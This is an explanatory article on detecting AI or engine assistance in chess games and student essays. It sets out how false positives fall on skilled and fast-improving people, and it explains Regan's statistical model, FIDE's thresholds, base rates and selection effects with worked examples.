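# Telling exceptional human work from AI assistance without punishing excellence

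## What is a detector of AI assistance, and whom can it wrong?

A detector of AI assistance is any test, software or human judge used to decide whether someone had help from AI on a piece of work. Chess officials use detectors on tournament games, universities use them on essays, and AI companies use related systems, called monitors, on the conduct of their users and of AI agents. Chess has needed detectors for longer than most fields because programs that outplay every human have been cheap for about two decades. All detectors sometimes flag honest people. People whose work is unusually good are at particular risk, because AI also produces good work and the finished product may not show whether a person or AI made it.

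In an invented but ordinary case, a sixteen-year-old with a chess rating of 2100, typical of a strong club player, enters a tournament and plays nine opponents rated 2300. She has studied hard all winter, the openings she prepared keep coming up, and she scores six and a half points out of nine, her best result ever. Afterwards someone runs her games through a chess program and finds that 228 of her 400 moves were the program's first choice. She had no phone, earpiece or accomplice. Whether 228 is suspicious depends on what one compares it with, and most problems with detectors start with that comparison.

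### Engines, ratings and matched moves

A chess engine is a program that searches very large numbers of possible continuations, values each candidate move in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), and ranks the candidates. Kenneth Regan, the University at Buffalo computer scientist who designed the statistical test that world chess uses, lists the engine Stockfish 16 at a rating of 3544 in his lecture slides *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

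These are Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If a player's rating lies D points above her opponent's, her expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. After the games, the system adds K × (actual score − expected score) to the player's rating, where K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, publishes a new rating list every month. It sets K at 40 for newcomers and most players under 18, at 20 for other players below 2400, and at 10 for anyone who has reached 2400 (FIDE, 2023).

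For the sixteen-year-old, FIDE's table gives an expected score of 0.24 against each opponent, or 2.16 points over nine games. She scored 4.34 more than that, so her rating rises by 174 points, to 2274. But six and a half out of nine against such opponents is the expected result for a player rated about 2466. Even at the fastest setting, her rating rises by less than half the gap between her old rating and 2466. This caution is deliberate and sensible, because one great tournament may be luck, but it leaves a player who really has improved underrated for some time.

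The count someone ran on her games is called move matching. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which a move scores 1 if it is the engine's top choice and 0 otherwise, and the match rate is the average score. A companion measure, centipawn loss, records how much worse each move was than the engine's best.

Honest chess players often choose the same move as an engine. Some positions have only one sensible move, such as taking back a piece, and even a beginner will find it. *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) compares counting these matches to counting heads in coin flips. A player rated near 2100 should match Stockfish 16 on about 50 moves in 100. The expected count rises from 39 for a modest club player rated 1400 to 61 for an elite player rated 2800. That is a difference of only 22 moves, and chance alone can easily shift a single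 player's count by five.

### What a text detector puts out

An essay has no best next word, so most text detectors rely in part on how predictable the wording is to a language model. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, gives the teacher a percentage and a copy of the essay with highlighted passages. According to Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, the percentage is the share of qualifying text that likely came from a large language model.

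A score of 40 percent means that the software attributes two fifths of the text to AI, but teachers can easily mistake it for a 40 percent chance that the student cheated. Nor can they learn from the score how often the software attributes that much of an honest student's text to AI. Turnitin itself describes the score as a single data point and leaves the decision to the educator.

### The vocabulary of error

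Six terms are enough to describe how a detector goes wrong. The examples come from chess and from an imaginary course with 1,000 essays, 50 of which had AI help.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | An honest person or an honest piece of work that the detector flags | A student writes every word of her essay and the software flags it |
| False-positive rate | The share of honest cases that the detector flags, overall or within a stated group | 19 flags among 950 honest essays: 2% |
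| Power | The share of real AI-assisted cases that the detector flags | 40 flags among 50 assisted essays: 80% |
| Base rate | The share of all cases that involve AI help, before any test | 50 assisted essays among 1,000: 5% |
| Baseline | The performance expected of an honest person of a given skill on the given task | A player with a rating of 2100 matches the engine on half her moves |
| z-score | How many standard deviations a result lies above its baseline | 10 matches above the baseline, with a standard deviation of 5: z = 2 |

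A false-positive rate should be stated for a particular group because it can differ between groups. Suppose that 30 of the 950 honest essays come from the best writers in the course, and that 6 of the 19 false positives are among them. Those writers have a false-positive rate of 20 percent, but a vendor could still truthfully quote the overall rate of 2 percent. The false-positive rate also differs from the chance that a flagged person is innocent, which depends on the base rate as well.

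A standard deviation measures how far a result typically falls from its average by chance. For coin flips, it is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of flips and p is the chance of heads. If we treat the sixteen-year-old's 400 moves as flips of a fair coin, her baseline is 200 matches, with a standard deviation of 10. Her 228 matches are 2.8 standard deviations above that baseline (z = 2.8).

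Regan's slides *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* translate the scale into odds: about 43 to 1 against for a z-score of 2, 740 to 1 for 3, and 32,000 to 1 for 4. Hers comes to roughly one tournament in 390. Those are the odds against an honest player *of that baseline* doing so well by chance. They are not the odds that she cheated, and they are only as good as the 2100 that went in at the start. (The official test is more refined than a coin, and corrects for the positions a player actually faced.)

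A detector's designer also has to choose the baseline. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes two options for chess, and an honest person can depart from either how humans in general play or how that particular player has played before.

### Two kinds of exceptional person

Some people are known to be exceptional: the world champion, or the student whose essays have been the best in the department for three years. They are at risk from a fixed-cutoff test, which holds everyone to the same limit whatever their skill. On Regan's figures, a player rated 2800 should match the engine about 244 times in 400 moves, well above the sixteen-year-old's count in their best week. An official who flagged every count above 230 would flag the 2800 player in about nine tournaments out of ten, but would not flag the sixteen-year-old.

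The obvious fix is a skill-adjusted test, which compares each person with the baseline for their own estimated skill. This largely avoids wrongly flagging the champion. It does much less for people who suddenly exceed their own record, because the skill estimate comes from that record. Fast-improving juniors are the standard example in chess. As ChessBase's *Elo Ratings* points out, they develop in large strides, and their current rating trails their true strength by a significant margin.

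Suppose the sixteen-year-old's real strength has reached 2400. A straight line through Regan's figures puts her baseline at about 219 matches instead of 200. The same 228 matches then give a z-score of 0.9, which honest players of that strength reach or beat nearly one time in five. Regan met this problem after the pandemic had frozen many young players' ratings. He wrote in the blog essay *Pandemic Lag* (2021) that relying on official ratings would have biased his reports towards false positives. In a later post, *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), he argued that a more accurate estimate of a junior's current strength can make her results far less surprising.

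Late developers are a less obvious group, and there seem to be many of them. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult performers in science, music, sport and chess. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults were nearly 90 percent different people over time, as were the top secondary school students and the later top university students. Some of this turnover is to be expected in such small groups, where a slight change in ranking pushes someone out. Still, an unremarkable early record is normal among people who later excel, so a judge who treats it as grounds for suspicion will suspect many of them.

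In the same review, however, the people who went furthest had mostly improved gradually in their early years. Unless the baseline is kept up to date, such steady progress would look like a leap. Chess ratings are revised every month, but universities have nothing comparable. When a student who wrote dull essays for two compulsory courses finds the subject she cares about, her lecturer may have only one old essay or a vague memory of her in seminars to compare her new work with.

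The two groups need nearly opposite things from a detector. Giving more weight to a person's past record protects established stars from false accusation but exposes newcomers to it, and giving the record less weight does the reverse.

### Resemblance, surprise and use

People who say that a detector "caught" someone may mean that the work resembles AI output, that it is better than they expected from this person, or that the person used AI. Of these, only using AI can be misconduct, and only where the rules forbid it.

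Resemblance is a property of the finished work. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a text's "genesis", the history of which words came from a human, an AI or a mixture of the two, and what prompts were used. Some definitions of AI-generated text depend on that history, specifically on whether a human produced the passage. Under others, a passage counts as human if all its short runs of words occur in a reference collection of human writing. The two kinds of definition can classify the same sentence differently, because an AI can reproduce a stock human phrase and a person can write something that no collection contains.

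A text's resemblance to AI writing can also change while its authorship stays human. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared papers by non-native English speakers before and after professional human editing, under company rules that banned AI rewriting. The same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Some of the shifts were too small to matter in practice. The larger ones cannot reflect a change from human to AI authorship, at least in the papers from before ChatGPT, because one human wrote them and another edited them.

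Work is surprising relative to a baseline, and it can be surprising without resembling AI output. Wenner (2016), in *Ken Regan '81*, quotes Regan on the difference: "Computers not only play better, they play different." A junior may win game after game with moves no engine would choose, or because her opponents blundered. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) accordingly treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests solely on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing above her rating. But the same regulations presume cheating once an approved statistical test gives a z-score above an official threshold. The z-score measures surprise relative to players of comparable Elo, so FIDE treats enough surprise as proof of engine use unless the player can rebut it.

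Universities also use surprise as evidence, though less formally. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score alone cannot support an allegation, and lists other evidence they might seek, including a considerable difference from the student's previous work. This is reasonable because students who hand in a chatbot's essay often do show such a difference, but so does a student who has found a subject that suits her. Dycke and colleagues propose a definition under which the reference collection is the author's own earlier writing, which, taken literally, would count a newly learned turn of phrase as AI.

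Whether someone used AI assistance depends on what happened while they worked. A phone in the playing hall bears on this directly, and so does process evidence, meaning evidence of how the work was made, such as drafts, edit history, timing, or the author's ability to explain it. But most of this history is lost. To obtain texts whose origins they knew, Dycke and colleagues had to build a special editor and record every change and prompt while 99 people wrote in it. Without such a record, a judge has to infer use from resemblance or surprise, and that inference can fail even in principle. Turk and Polson point out that two players can have identical match rates although one is simply strong and the other took an engine's help on the hardest positions.

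Whether assistance counts as cheating depends on the rules. FIDE's definition of cheating covers the deliberate use of devices or outside advice *during a game*. A player who studies an opening with an engine at home, memorises twenty moves and plays them the next day will match the engine perfectly for those moves without breaking any rule. The line is harder to find in education. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites an analysis of 24 academic integrity policies, which found that they define permitted and prohibited AI use inconsistently, often in language vague enough to leave the matter to the individual instructor. *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (Kuykendall, 2023) reports Turnitin's remark that even a very high proportion of AI's statistical signatures need not indicate misconduct, because some teachers ask their students to use AI.

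Dycke and colleagues express part of this as a parameter, the share of AI-written words at which a document counts as AI-generated. If a chatbot wrote 30 percent of an essay's words, the essay counts as AI-generated at a threshold of 20 percent but not at 50 percent. No detector can determine the right threshold from the text, so the teacher or the institution has to choose it, preferably before the student starts writing.

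## Why do false accusations fall on the most skilled?

Skilled people attract false accusations for four reasons, and chess offers data on each. First, the best players' honest results fall closest to any fixed cutoff. Second, a test adjusted for skill relies on past results, which understate the current ability of players who are improving fast. Third, officials and opponents scrutinize winners most closely. Fourth, because few players cheat, even a very rare score can come from an honest player more often than one would think.

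The worked examples below again treat moves as coin flips, so scores in a real case would differ somewhat. They use the match rates from Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*: 39 percent at a rating of 1400, 50 percent near 2100, and 61 percent at 2800. The match rate therefore rises by about 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points.

### One limit for everyone

Suppose a chess site flags anyone who matches the engine on more than 65 percent of 270 moves, roughly what ten games yield once the memorised openings are left out. For an honest player rated 2800, the standard deviation of the match rate is

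√(0.61 × 0.39 / 270) ≈ 0.030,

or 3 percentage points. The limit is therefore only 1.35 standard deviations above her baseline, and she exceeds it about 9 percent of the time. Over ten such events the site will more likely than not flag her at least once. An honest 2100 player exceeds the limit about once in 2.4 million events. For an honest 1400 player the limit is almost nine standard deviations away, so the site will practically never flag him.

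The rule is also bad at catching cheaters. If the 1400 player takes enough engine help to play like the 2800 player, he also matches the engine 61 percent of the time, and the site flags him at the same 9 percent rate. A skill-adjusted test would easily catch him, because he is 22 percentage points above his own baseline, a z-score of 7.4.

Raising the limit helps the champion, but there isn't much room to raise it. As Regan notes in *Should These Quantities Be Linear*, the top engines agree with one another only 75 to 80 percent of the time at his settings. A fixed cutoff has to fit between that figure and the human elite's 61 percent. A 2100 player who lets an engine choose every other move matches about 64 percent overall, and the 65 percent limit catches her about one time in three. Moving the limit to 70 percent cuts the champion's risk from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent, but the site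 then catches the cheat less than 2 percent of the time. Turk and Polson make the same point about elite play in general, where honest accuracy is already so high that a method based only on its level has little margin.

More data protects the champion because her match rate settles closer to her true baseline of 61 percent. Over 1,000 moves, her risk of exceeding the 65 percent limit falls to about half a percent. This holds only because the limit is above her true baseline. If a wrong estimate of her baseline puts the limit below her true rate, more data makes a false accusation more likely.

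### A rating the player has outgrown

Take a player whose rating is 2100 but whose real strength is 2300. A skill-adjusted test expects her to match 50 percent of the time, and she honestly matches a little over 53. The error adds to her z-score by

d × √(n / (p(1 − p))),

where d is the gap between her true match rate and the assumed one (0.031), p is the assumed rate (0.50) and n is the number of moves. Chance variation in her match rate shrinks as the moves accumulate, while the gap stays the same size, so the addition grows with the square root of n.

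FIDE's threshold for online chess is a z-score of 4.25. An honest player with a correct rating passes it about once in 94,000 tests. For the underrated player the chances are these:

| Moves examined | Added to her z-score | Chance of passing z = 4.25 | Compared with a correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 1.0 | 1 in 1,500 | 60 times higher |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1 in 84 | 1,100 times higher |
| 4,600 | 4.25 | 1 in 2 | 47,000 times higher |

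The last row is extreme, since 4,600 moves is about 170 games and a sensible official would update her rating before then. But it shows that when a rating is stale, more evidence can make an honest player look guiltier, which is the opposite of what most people expect. An investigator who is unsure about ten games will naturally ask for forty more, and those games will strengthen the false case against her. A more sensitive test has the same effect, because a test that is better at separating 2300 players from 2100 players is also more likely to flag an honest player who is rated 2100 but now plays at 2300.

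A gap of 200 points is realistic. In July 2023, three years after the pandemic interrupted rated play, Regan monitored two large Opens, in Astana and Biel. He estimated that well over half of the players were stronger than their ratings, with average corrections of 229 and 242 points. He checked these corrections against his Intrinsic Performance Ratings, which he computes from the quality of the moves, not the results. The corrected averages came within 6 points of the measured ones in Astana and within 25 in Biel. The gap can also vary widely within one event. *Pandemic Lag* reports that at the 2021 US junior championships, his average correction was 199 points for the ten young women and 57 for the ten players in the other section, most of whom already had higher ratings.

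Individual gaps can be much larger. The Indian junior Sarayu Velpula was rated 1845 when she beat several much stronger players at a Spanish Open in 2023, and rumors of cheating began. Regan's formula put her real strength at 2398. On the coin-flip model, an honest player with a gap that wide passes z = 4.25 over 270 moves about one time in twelve. Regan's alternative version of the formula, which assumes smaller gains for teenage girls, gives 2224, which would make the chance about one in ninety. Her risk therefore differs by a factor of seven or eight between two reasonable estimates by the same expert.

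Playing more games does not always correct an underrated player's rating. Velpula's rating had ten updates between December 2021 and June 2023 and went slightly down. All the events were in India, where many of her opponents were presumably underrated too. As Regan remarks, a player who holds her own against people who are 400 points underrated will stay 400 points underrated herself. A whole group can improve together without its ratings showing it, until one member plays abroad.

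Established champions have a milder form of the problem. Their ratings are current, but so few humans play at their level that the baseline is less certain. In his slides in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan warns of noise in his fitted parameters above a rating of about 2575. If a 2800 player's true match rate were 62.5 percent instead of the assumed 61, her chance of exceeding z = 4.25 over 270 moves would be about eight times what the bell curve implies.

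In real cases Regan makes a separate estimate of the accused player's strength rather than simply accepting the published rating. That removes much of the danger when he handles the case, but it doesn't protect a player whose opponent runs her games through an engine at home and looks up her rating.

### Who gets examined

Regan's essay *Littlewood's Law* (2013) explains the effect of selection with a bag of 100 marbles. If you draw one blindly, the chance that it is shiny enough to count as a one-in-a-hundred marble is 1 in 100. If you spill the bag onto a white carpet and pick up the one that catches your eye, the chance is about 63 percent. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. A result that is rare in a single test becomes likely to appear somewhere when there are many places to look.

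A chess player attracts attention when she wins a tournament or beats people rated 300 points above her. Players with good results also tend to match the engine's moves more often, so she is likely to have one of the highest z-scores in the field. Suppose officials at a 100-player Open test only the player with the most striking performance, and she also has the highest z-score. If every player is honest, her z-score will still be above 3 about one time in eight, whereas a standard normal table gives a probability of 1 in 741 for a single player.

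The numbers are larger for chess as a whole. Regan estimates that FIDE prize events produce close to 100,000 player records a year. If all those players were honest, about 135 of the records would still have a z-score above 3, and about three would have one above 4. A score above 5 would occur about once in 35 years. In 2013, when he counted only about 1,000 performances a week in a popular online collection of games, he expected an honest z-score of 4 about once every seven months and a 5 about once every 60 years. As officials examine more games, more honest players will exceed the same threshold.

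Most of these outliers never learn that they stood out. When Regan screened the games of 2023, one player rated in the 1400s had a raw score five standard deviations above expectation. (Screening is a cruder first stage, and he does not use it to judge anyone.) The player had earned only four points out of nine, and nobody accuses someone who loses more than he wins. The same raw score from a tournament leader would have prompted a request for the full test.

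Strong players are also easier to examine. About 85 percent of the players on FIDE's list have ratings below 2000, but databases preserve relatively few of their games, while anyone with a laptop can check a grandmaster's career. Professionals also play a lot. Regan considers one who has entered 150 tournaments in 25 years. If the results are independent, like coin flips, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one of them would look like a one-in-a-hundred performance.

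Accusers can pick out a player's most suspicious games, just as they can pick out the most suspicious players. An honest 2100 player who plays nine games of 30 counted moves will match the engine on about 15 moves in a typical game, but on about 19 in the best of the nine. That rate of 63 percent is higher than a world-class player's average. Regan describes a subtler kind of selection. An engine's top choice can change as it searches, and a suspicious opponent may count a match if the player's move was the top choice at any moment. Accusers can make the same mistake with long winning streaks. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, analysed a dispute over a score of 45.5 points from 46 online games and concluded that the accuser had confused the small probability of such a streak with the probability of innocence.

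On Chess.com, a report from a player almost always triggers an automatic review of some elements of the reported player's games, according to the site's *Fair Play Update* (2026) for March. Presumably people report opponents who beat them far more often than opponents they beat. Reviewing reported players is a reasonable way to find cheats, but it means that the players under review are mostly winners.

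The same company has published figures that help show how strongly an unexpectedly good result suggests cheating in Titled Tuesday, its regular prize event for players with official titles such as grandmaster. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, by TarjeiJS, reports that over one year 674 participants overperformed at least once by the company's statistical model, and 3,666 never did. The company later closed 3.6 percent of the first group's accounts for cheating in the event and 0.7 percent of the second's. Overperformers were therefore about five times as likely to have their accounts closed, but more than 96 percent of them kept their accounts. About 26 of the 50 closures were of players who had never overperformed. Closures are an imperfect measure of guilt, since some cheats escape and the company may rely partly on the same statistics. Still, anyone who treated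 overperformance as proof would have accused hundreds of players against whom the company found too little evidence to act.

### What a high score is worth

Regan borrows an example from medicine, in which a test is 99.9 percent accurate and the cancer it detects affects 1 person in 10,000. If 10,000 people take the test, the one who has the cancer will test positive, and so will about ten who don't. The odds are therefore ten to one that someone who tests positive is healthy. If the disease is instead Covid, with 1 person in 100 infected, the same test finds 100 true cases and still makes about ten errors, so the odds are ten to one that a positive result is right.

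The general rule, with b for the base rate, is

odds of cheating after a flag = b / (1 − b) × power / false-positive rate.

For b, Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online, with a higher rate among children. The in-person figure is mostly his own judgement from long experience, while the online figure has more evidence to support it. Chess.com's *Fair Play Report* on Titled Tuesday counted how many more players overperformed than chance would explain and divided that surplus by the number of participants. The result was almost always below 2 percent, and the company closed the accounts of 1.1 percent of participants over the year. Regan broadly agreed with the report's findings in *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, having reproduced an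 earlier analysis of the same event within his own framework. Across the whole site, the company closed the accounts of 0.52 percent of active users for cheating in January, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). These percentages cover different populations and periods, and none of them includes cheats who went unnoticed, but they are all within Regan's online range.

FIDE's rules set the threshold at z = 5.00 for in-person games and 4.25 for online games. An honest player with a correct baseline exceeds the in-person threshold about once in 3.5 million tests. The odds also depend on the test's power (its chance of flagging a cheater), which nobody knows well, so the table gives three values.

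| Setting and base rate | Power 100% | Power 50% | Power 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, z = 5, 1 in 10,000 | 350 to 1 | 170 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| In person, z = 5, 1 in 5,000 | 700 to 1 | 350 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| Online, z = 4.25, 1 in 50 | 1,900 to 1 | 950 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| Online, z = 4.25, 1 in 200 | 470 to 1 | 240 to 1 | 47 to 1 |

FIDE puts the online odds at "about 1,000-to-1" against fair play. That figure is consistent with a base rate of 2 percent and a test that catches half of cheats, or a base rate of about 1 percent and a test that catches them all. If the base rate is at the lower end of Regan's range, or the test misses most cheats, the figure is too high.

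The two thresholds differ only because the base rates of cheating differ. An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 32,000 times. Online, where the base rate is 2 percent, that score gives odds of more than 600 to 1 that the player cheated. In person, where the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the odds are about 3 to 1, and only if the test catches every cheater. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, calls that a mere "balance of probability" and insufficient.

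Regan argues in the same slides that low power need not matter, but his report that honest players' z-scores follow the bell curve implies that it does. If they follow that curve, the threshold alone determines how many honest players are flagged. A test that misses nine cheats in ten then produces a tenth as many true flags as one that catches them all, and just as many false ones. Regan assumes instead that a test that registers only a tenth of the real cheats will also register only a tenth of the brilliant honest performances, which would keep the ratio between them the same. Low power is a real possibility because some cheats take very little help. In Turk and Polson's simulations, their detector had almost no power over 40 games against someone who used an engine for five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game.

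Regan asks in his 2025 slides whether correcting for the base rate and correcting for the number of players tested are separate considerations or overlap. They overlap when officials test everyone, so making both corrections would overcorrect. Among 100,000 in-person records with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there are ten cheats. If the test has perfect power, all ten pass z = 5, along with an expected 0.03 honest players, which gives the same odds of 350 to 1 as before. Testing more people makes it more likely that some innocent person is flagged, but it does not make any particular flagged person more likely to be innocent. Selection by results is harder to correct for, because striking winners include a disproportionate number of both cheats and honest players having an exceptionally good week.

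These odds hold only if the bell curve's false-positive rate applies to the player, and it doesn't apply to an underrated one. If an official takes at face value a rating that is 200 points too low, as in the earlier example, the odds that a flagged player cheated are much lower. Online, after 270 moves, they are about 30 to 1 even with perfect power and a base rate of 2 percent, compared with 1,900 to 1 for a player with a correct rating. In person, at z = 5, they fall to between 3 and 6 to 1. If the official gathers 1,000 moves to be safe, the odds reverse, and there are between 6 and 13 honest players for every cheat among the underrated players who pass the threshold.

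## How do chess officials test for engine help?

Some chess moves are easier to predict than others, which the coin-flip examples so far have ignored. Almost everyone takes back a queen, but a quiet position may offer five reasonable moves. For each position a player faced, the official test therefore estimates how likely someone with her rating was to choose each legal move, then compares those estimates with what she played. FIDE's 2024 regulations name Kenneth Regan's method as the only one currently approved. According to Time, he has run his software on more than a million games since 2020.

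Regan took up the problem in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov were playing for the world title. Topalov's manager published figures on how often Kramnik's moves matched those of the engine Fritz 9. Goldowsky explains in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* that nobody could check the figures properly because nobody knew how long the engine had spent on each move or how many moves were forced. Regan said in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that he mostly could not reproduce them. ChessBase reports that he confirmed one figure, a match of over 80 percent in the second game, but found the rate quite normal once he excluded forced moves.

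### From engine values to expected matches

First, an engine gives every legal move a value in pawns. The model uses almost no other information about the position. It has "no pieces, no board geometry" (Regan, 2024, *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*).

The values then need rescaling. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth found that strong players' average error nearly doubles when they are half a pawn ahead, compared with a level position. This is probably because people judge a loss in proportion to the advantage one side already has, rather than because masters play half as well with a small lead. The model therefore gives each small slice of lost value a weight of 1/(1 + |v|), where v is the evaluation at that point. Going from level to one pawn down is a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on the new scale, while going from three pawns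 up to two pawns up is a loss of only 0.29. The rescaled loss of the i-th move is δ_i, and the engine's first choice has δ_1 = 0.

The model describes a player with two numbers. The first is *sensitivity*, s, which despite its name is lower for players who notice small differences between moves. The second is *consistency*, c, which is higher for players who rarely make large mistakes. The model normally sets both from the player's rating, using averages over in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal strength.

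In the simple version of the model, the probability of each move is a multiple of p_1, the probability of the engine's first choice:

p_i = p_1 · exp(−(δ_i/s)^c).

The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1, which determines p_1. The trouble is that this version greatly underestimates how often people play the second-best and third-best moves. Regan's working model, the double-log version, makes each probability a *power* of p_1 instead:

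p_i = p_1^(exp((δ_i/s)^c)).

(The paper with Macieja and Haworth prints a minus sign inside the exponential. Read literally, that would make bad moves more likely than good ones, and the later slides leave it out.)

Take a level position with three legal moves. Move A keeps the balance, B costs a tenth of a pawn and C costs a whole pawn, so the values of δ are 0, 0.095 and 0.69. Goldowsky lists typical profiles of s = 0.154 and c = 0.455 for play at a level of 1900, and s = 0.082 and c = 0.515 for 2700. Those profiles give the following probabilities:

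| Move | 1900, simple | 2700, simple | 1900, double-log | 2700, double-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best move | 63% | 72% | 62% | 68% |
| B, costs 0.1 pawn | 28% | 24% | 35% | 32% |
| C, costs 1 pawn | 9% | 4% | 3% | 0.04% |

The profiles belong to the double-log model, so the simple columns only illustrate how the two models differ in shape. In the double-log columns, an 800-point rating gap changes the chance of playing the best move by only 6 percentage points. The gap in blunder rates is much larger, with the weaker player blundering about once in 31 tries and the stronger about once in 2,400.

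Now suppose that the 1900 player faces 200 positions like this one. Her expected number of matches is the sum of the p_1 values, 200 × 0.622 = 124.4. Each position also adds p_1(1 − p_1) to the variance, which comes to 47, so the standard deviation is about 6.9. If she matches the engine 145 times, her z-score is

z = (145 − 124.4) / 6.9 ≈ 3.0.

The same count would give the 2700 player a z-score of only 1.4.

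This calculation assumes that moves are independent, which isn't quite true, since a single plan may determine several moves in a row. Regan allows for this by lowering z-scores by 10 to 15 percent, which would reduce the player's 3.0 to between 2.55 and 2.7.

The full model also uses the values the engine gave each move earlier in its search. These values help identify traps, which are moves that look good until one looks further and which weaker players fall for more often. The model can therefore predict that an inferior move is the most likely choice, and it does so in about 15 percent of positions. The parameter that first governed this made the model unstable, so Regan replaced it with a more limited one for choices between equally good moves.

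### Three tests and a performance rating

FIDE's regulations list three tests, each of which produces a z-score:

- *Move matching* counts how often the player chose the engine's first move.
- *Equal-top value* also counts moves that the engine values as highly as its first. About 8 to 10 percent of positions have more than one such move, and which of them the engine happens to list first has little to do with skill.
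- *Average scaled difference* measures the average δ that the player lost per move.

In the three-move example, the 1900 player loses an average of 0.055 per move and the 2700 player 0.031, so the average scaled difference separates them much better than their match rates do. It also helps catch a cheat who plays the engine's second or third choice to avoid attention, because those moves usually lose very little value. FIDE combines the three results into one overall z-score, although the regulations contain no formula for this.

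A 1979 tournament in Montreal shows why the baseline has to depend on the positions. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place, but *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) reports that Tal matched the engine on 61.6 percent of his moves, the highest rate in the field, and Karpov on 49.9 percent, the lowest by more than two percentage points. Karpov, then world champion, preferred quiet manoeuvring, where many moves are nearly equal. Based on the positions each man faced, the model predicted 56.8 percent for Tal and 51.0 percent for Karpov, so about half of the gap between them came from the kind of chess they played.

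A player can have a high match rate and still play a poor tournament. Grandmaster Le Quang Liem had a match rate of 69.1 percent at the 2012 Aeroflot tournament, one of his worse events, where he scored 3.5 points out of nine. The 65 percent limit from the earlier example would have flagged him.

The model can also run in reverse. Instead of taking s and c from a rating, Regan can look for the values that best fit a player's actual moves. He then calculates how much value someone with that profile would lose per move on a fixed set of world championship games, and converts the answer to the Elo scale. In the version by Regan and colleagues, the conversion is

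Intrinsic Performance Rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected loss per move.

A difference of 100 rating points corresponds to an expected loss of only 0.0065 pawns per move, so measuring it takes a great many moves. Regan's later analysis of Montreal puts Karpov at 2625 ± 155 and Tal at 2730 ± 185, although Karpov's official rating was 90 points higher than Tal's. Even after 18 games each, the ranges overlap too much to tell who played better.

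The results vary even more in an ordinary open tournament. Regan and colleagues calculated Intrinsic Performance Ratings for 31 of the stronger players at the 2011 Canadian Open. One player with a national rating of 2647 received a 2963, higher than any human rating in history, and another with a rating of 2439 received a 1939.

Selecting only some of a player's moves can distort the figure even more. When Regan took only the moves that players at the 2024 Candidates tournaments had made within five seconds, their quality was well above 3000. For moves that took at least ten minutes, it was about 2200. Players move quickly when the move is easy or they already know it, and they think for ten minutes when they are in difficulty. An accuser could therefore make almost any grandmaster look like an engine by picking out their fastest moves.

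The z-scores come directly from the three tests, with the profile set in advance. Regan told Goldowsky that this performance rating "does not have forensic standing". Oxera's *Computer move?*, a critique of the method by an economics consultancy, mistakenly describes the cheating test as a comparison between the performance rating and the player's official one.

### Screening before judgment

The full model takes hours of computing per game, so Regan begins with a faster screening test. It measures how often a player's moves match the engine's and the player's average loss, by default from move 9 to move 60, and compares them with broad averages for the player's rating. It converts the result to a scale based on 100 coin flips, where 50 is normal and the standard deviation is 5. A score of 65 or higher occurs naturally about 1 time in 750, and a score of 70 or higher about 1 time in 30,000.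 Officials can have the scores within an hour of the end of play.

Regan suggests in his guide that arbiters may dismiss a complaint if the score is below 60, unless they have more specific evidence. They may look further if the score is above 60, and a tournament leader who scores above 70 is a candidate for the full test. An occasional 65 is not surprising at a very large event. The reports also cover the opponents' play, so when a string of upsets raises suspicion, an arbiter can often see that the losers made more mistakes than usual.

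Regan insists that only the full test can support a statistical judgment. He writes that it most often shows that the player's positions were more forcing than average, and players who screened above 65 often drop back into the normal range.

This correction can be large enough to explain all of the 1900 player's 145 matches. Suppose that 60 of her 200 positions were simple recaptures, which she would find 97 percent of the time, and the other 140 were like the three-move example. Her expected number of matches is then 58.2 + 87.1 = 145.3. Her actual total is about what one would expect from an honest player, and her z-score falls from 3.0 to about zero.

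Regan has resisted technology that would give arbiters full-test results immediately, because he wants to slow down what he calls a "rush to judgment". That seems wise, but a player with an alarming screening score may have to finish the tournament under suspicion while she waits hours or days for evidence that could clear her.

### The three thresholds

FIDE applies the thresholds of 5.00 in person and 4.25 online when it has no other evidence. In the University at Buffalo's *Chess cheating more common online, says UB expert* (2025), Regan put the number of in-person cases at five to ten a year.

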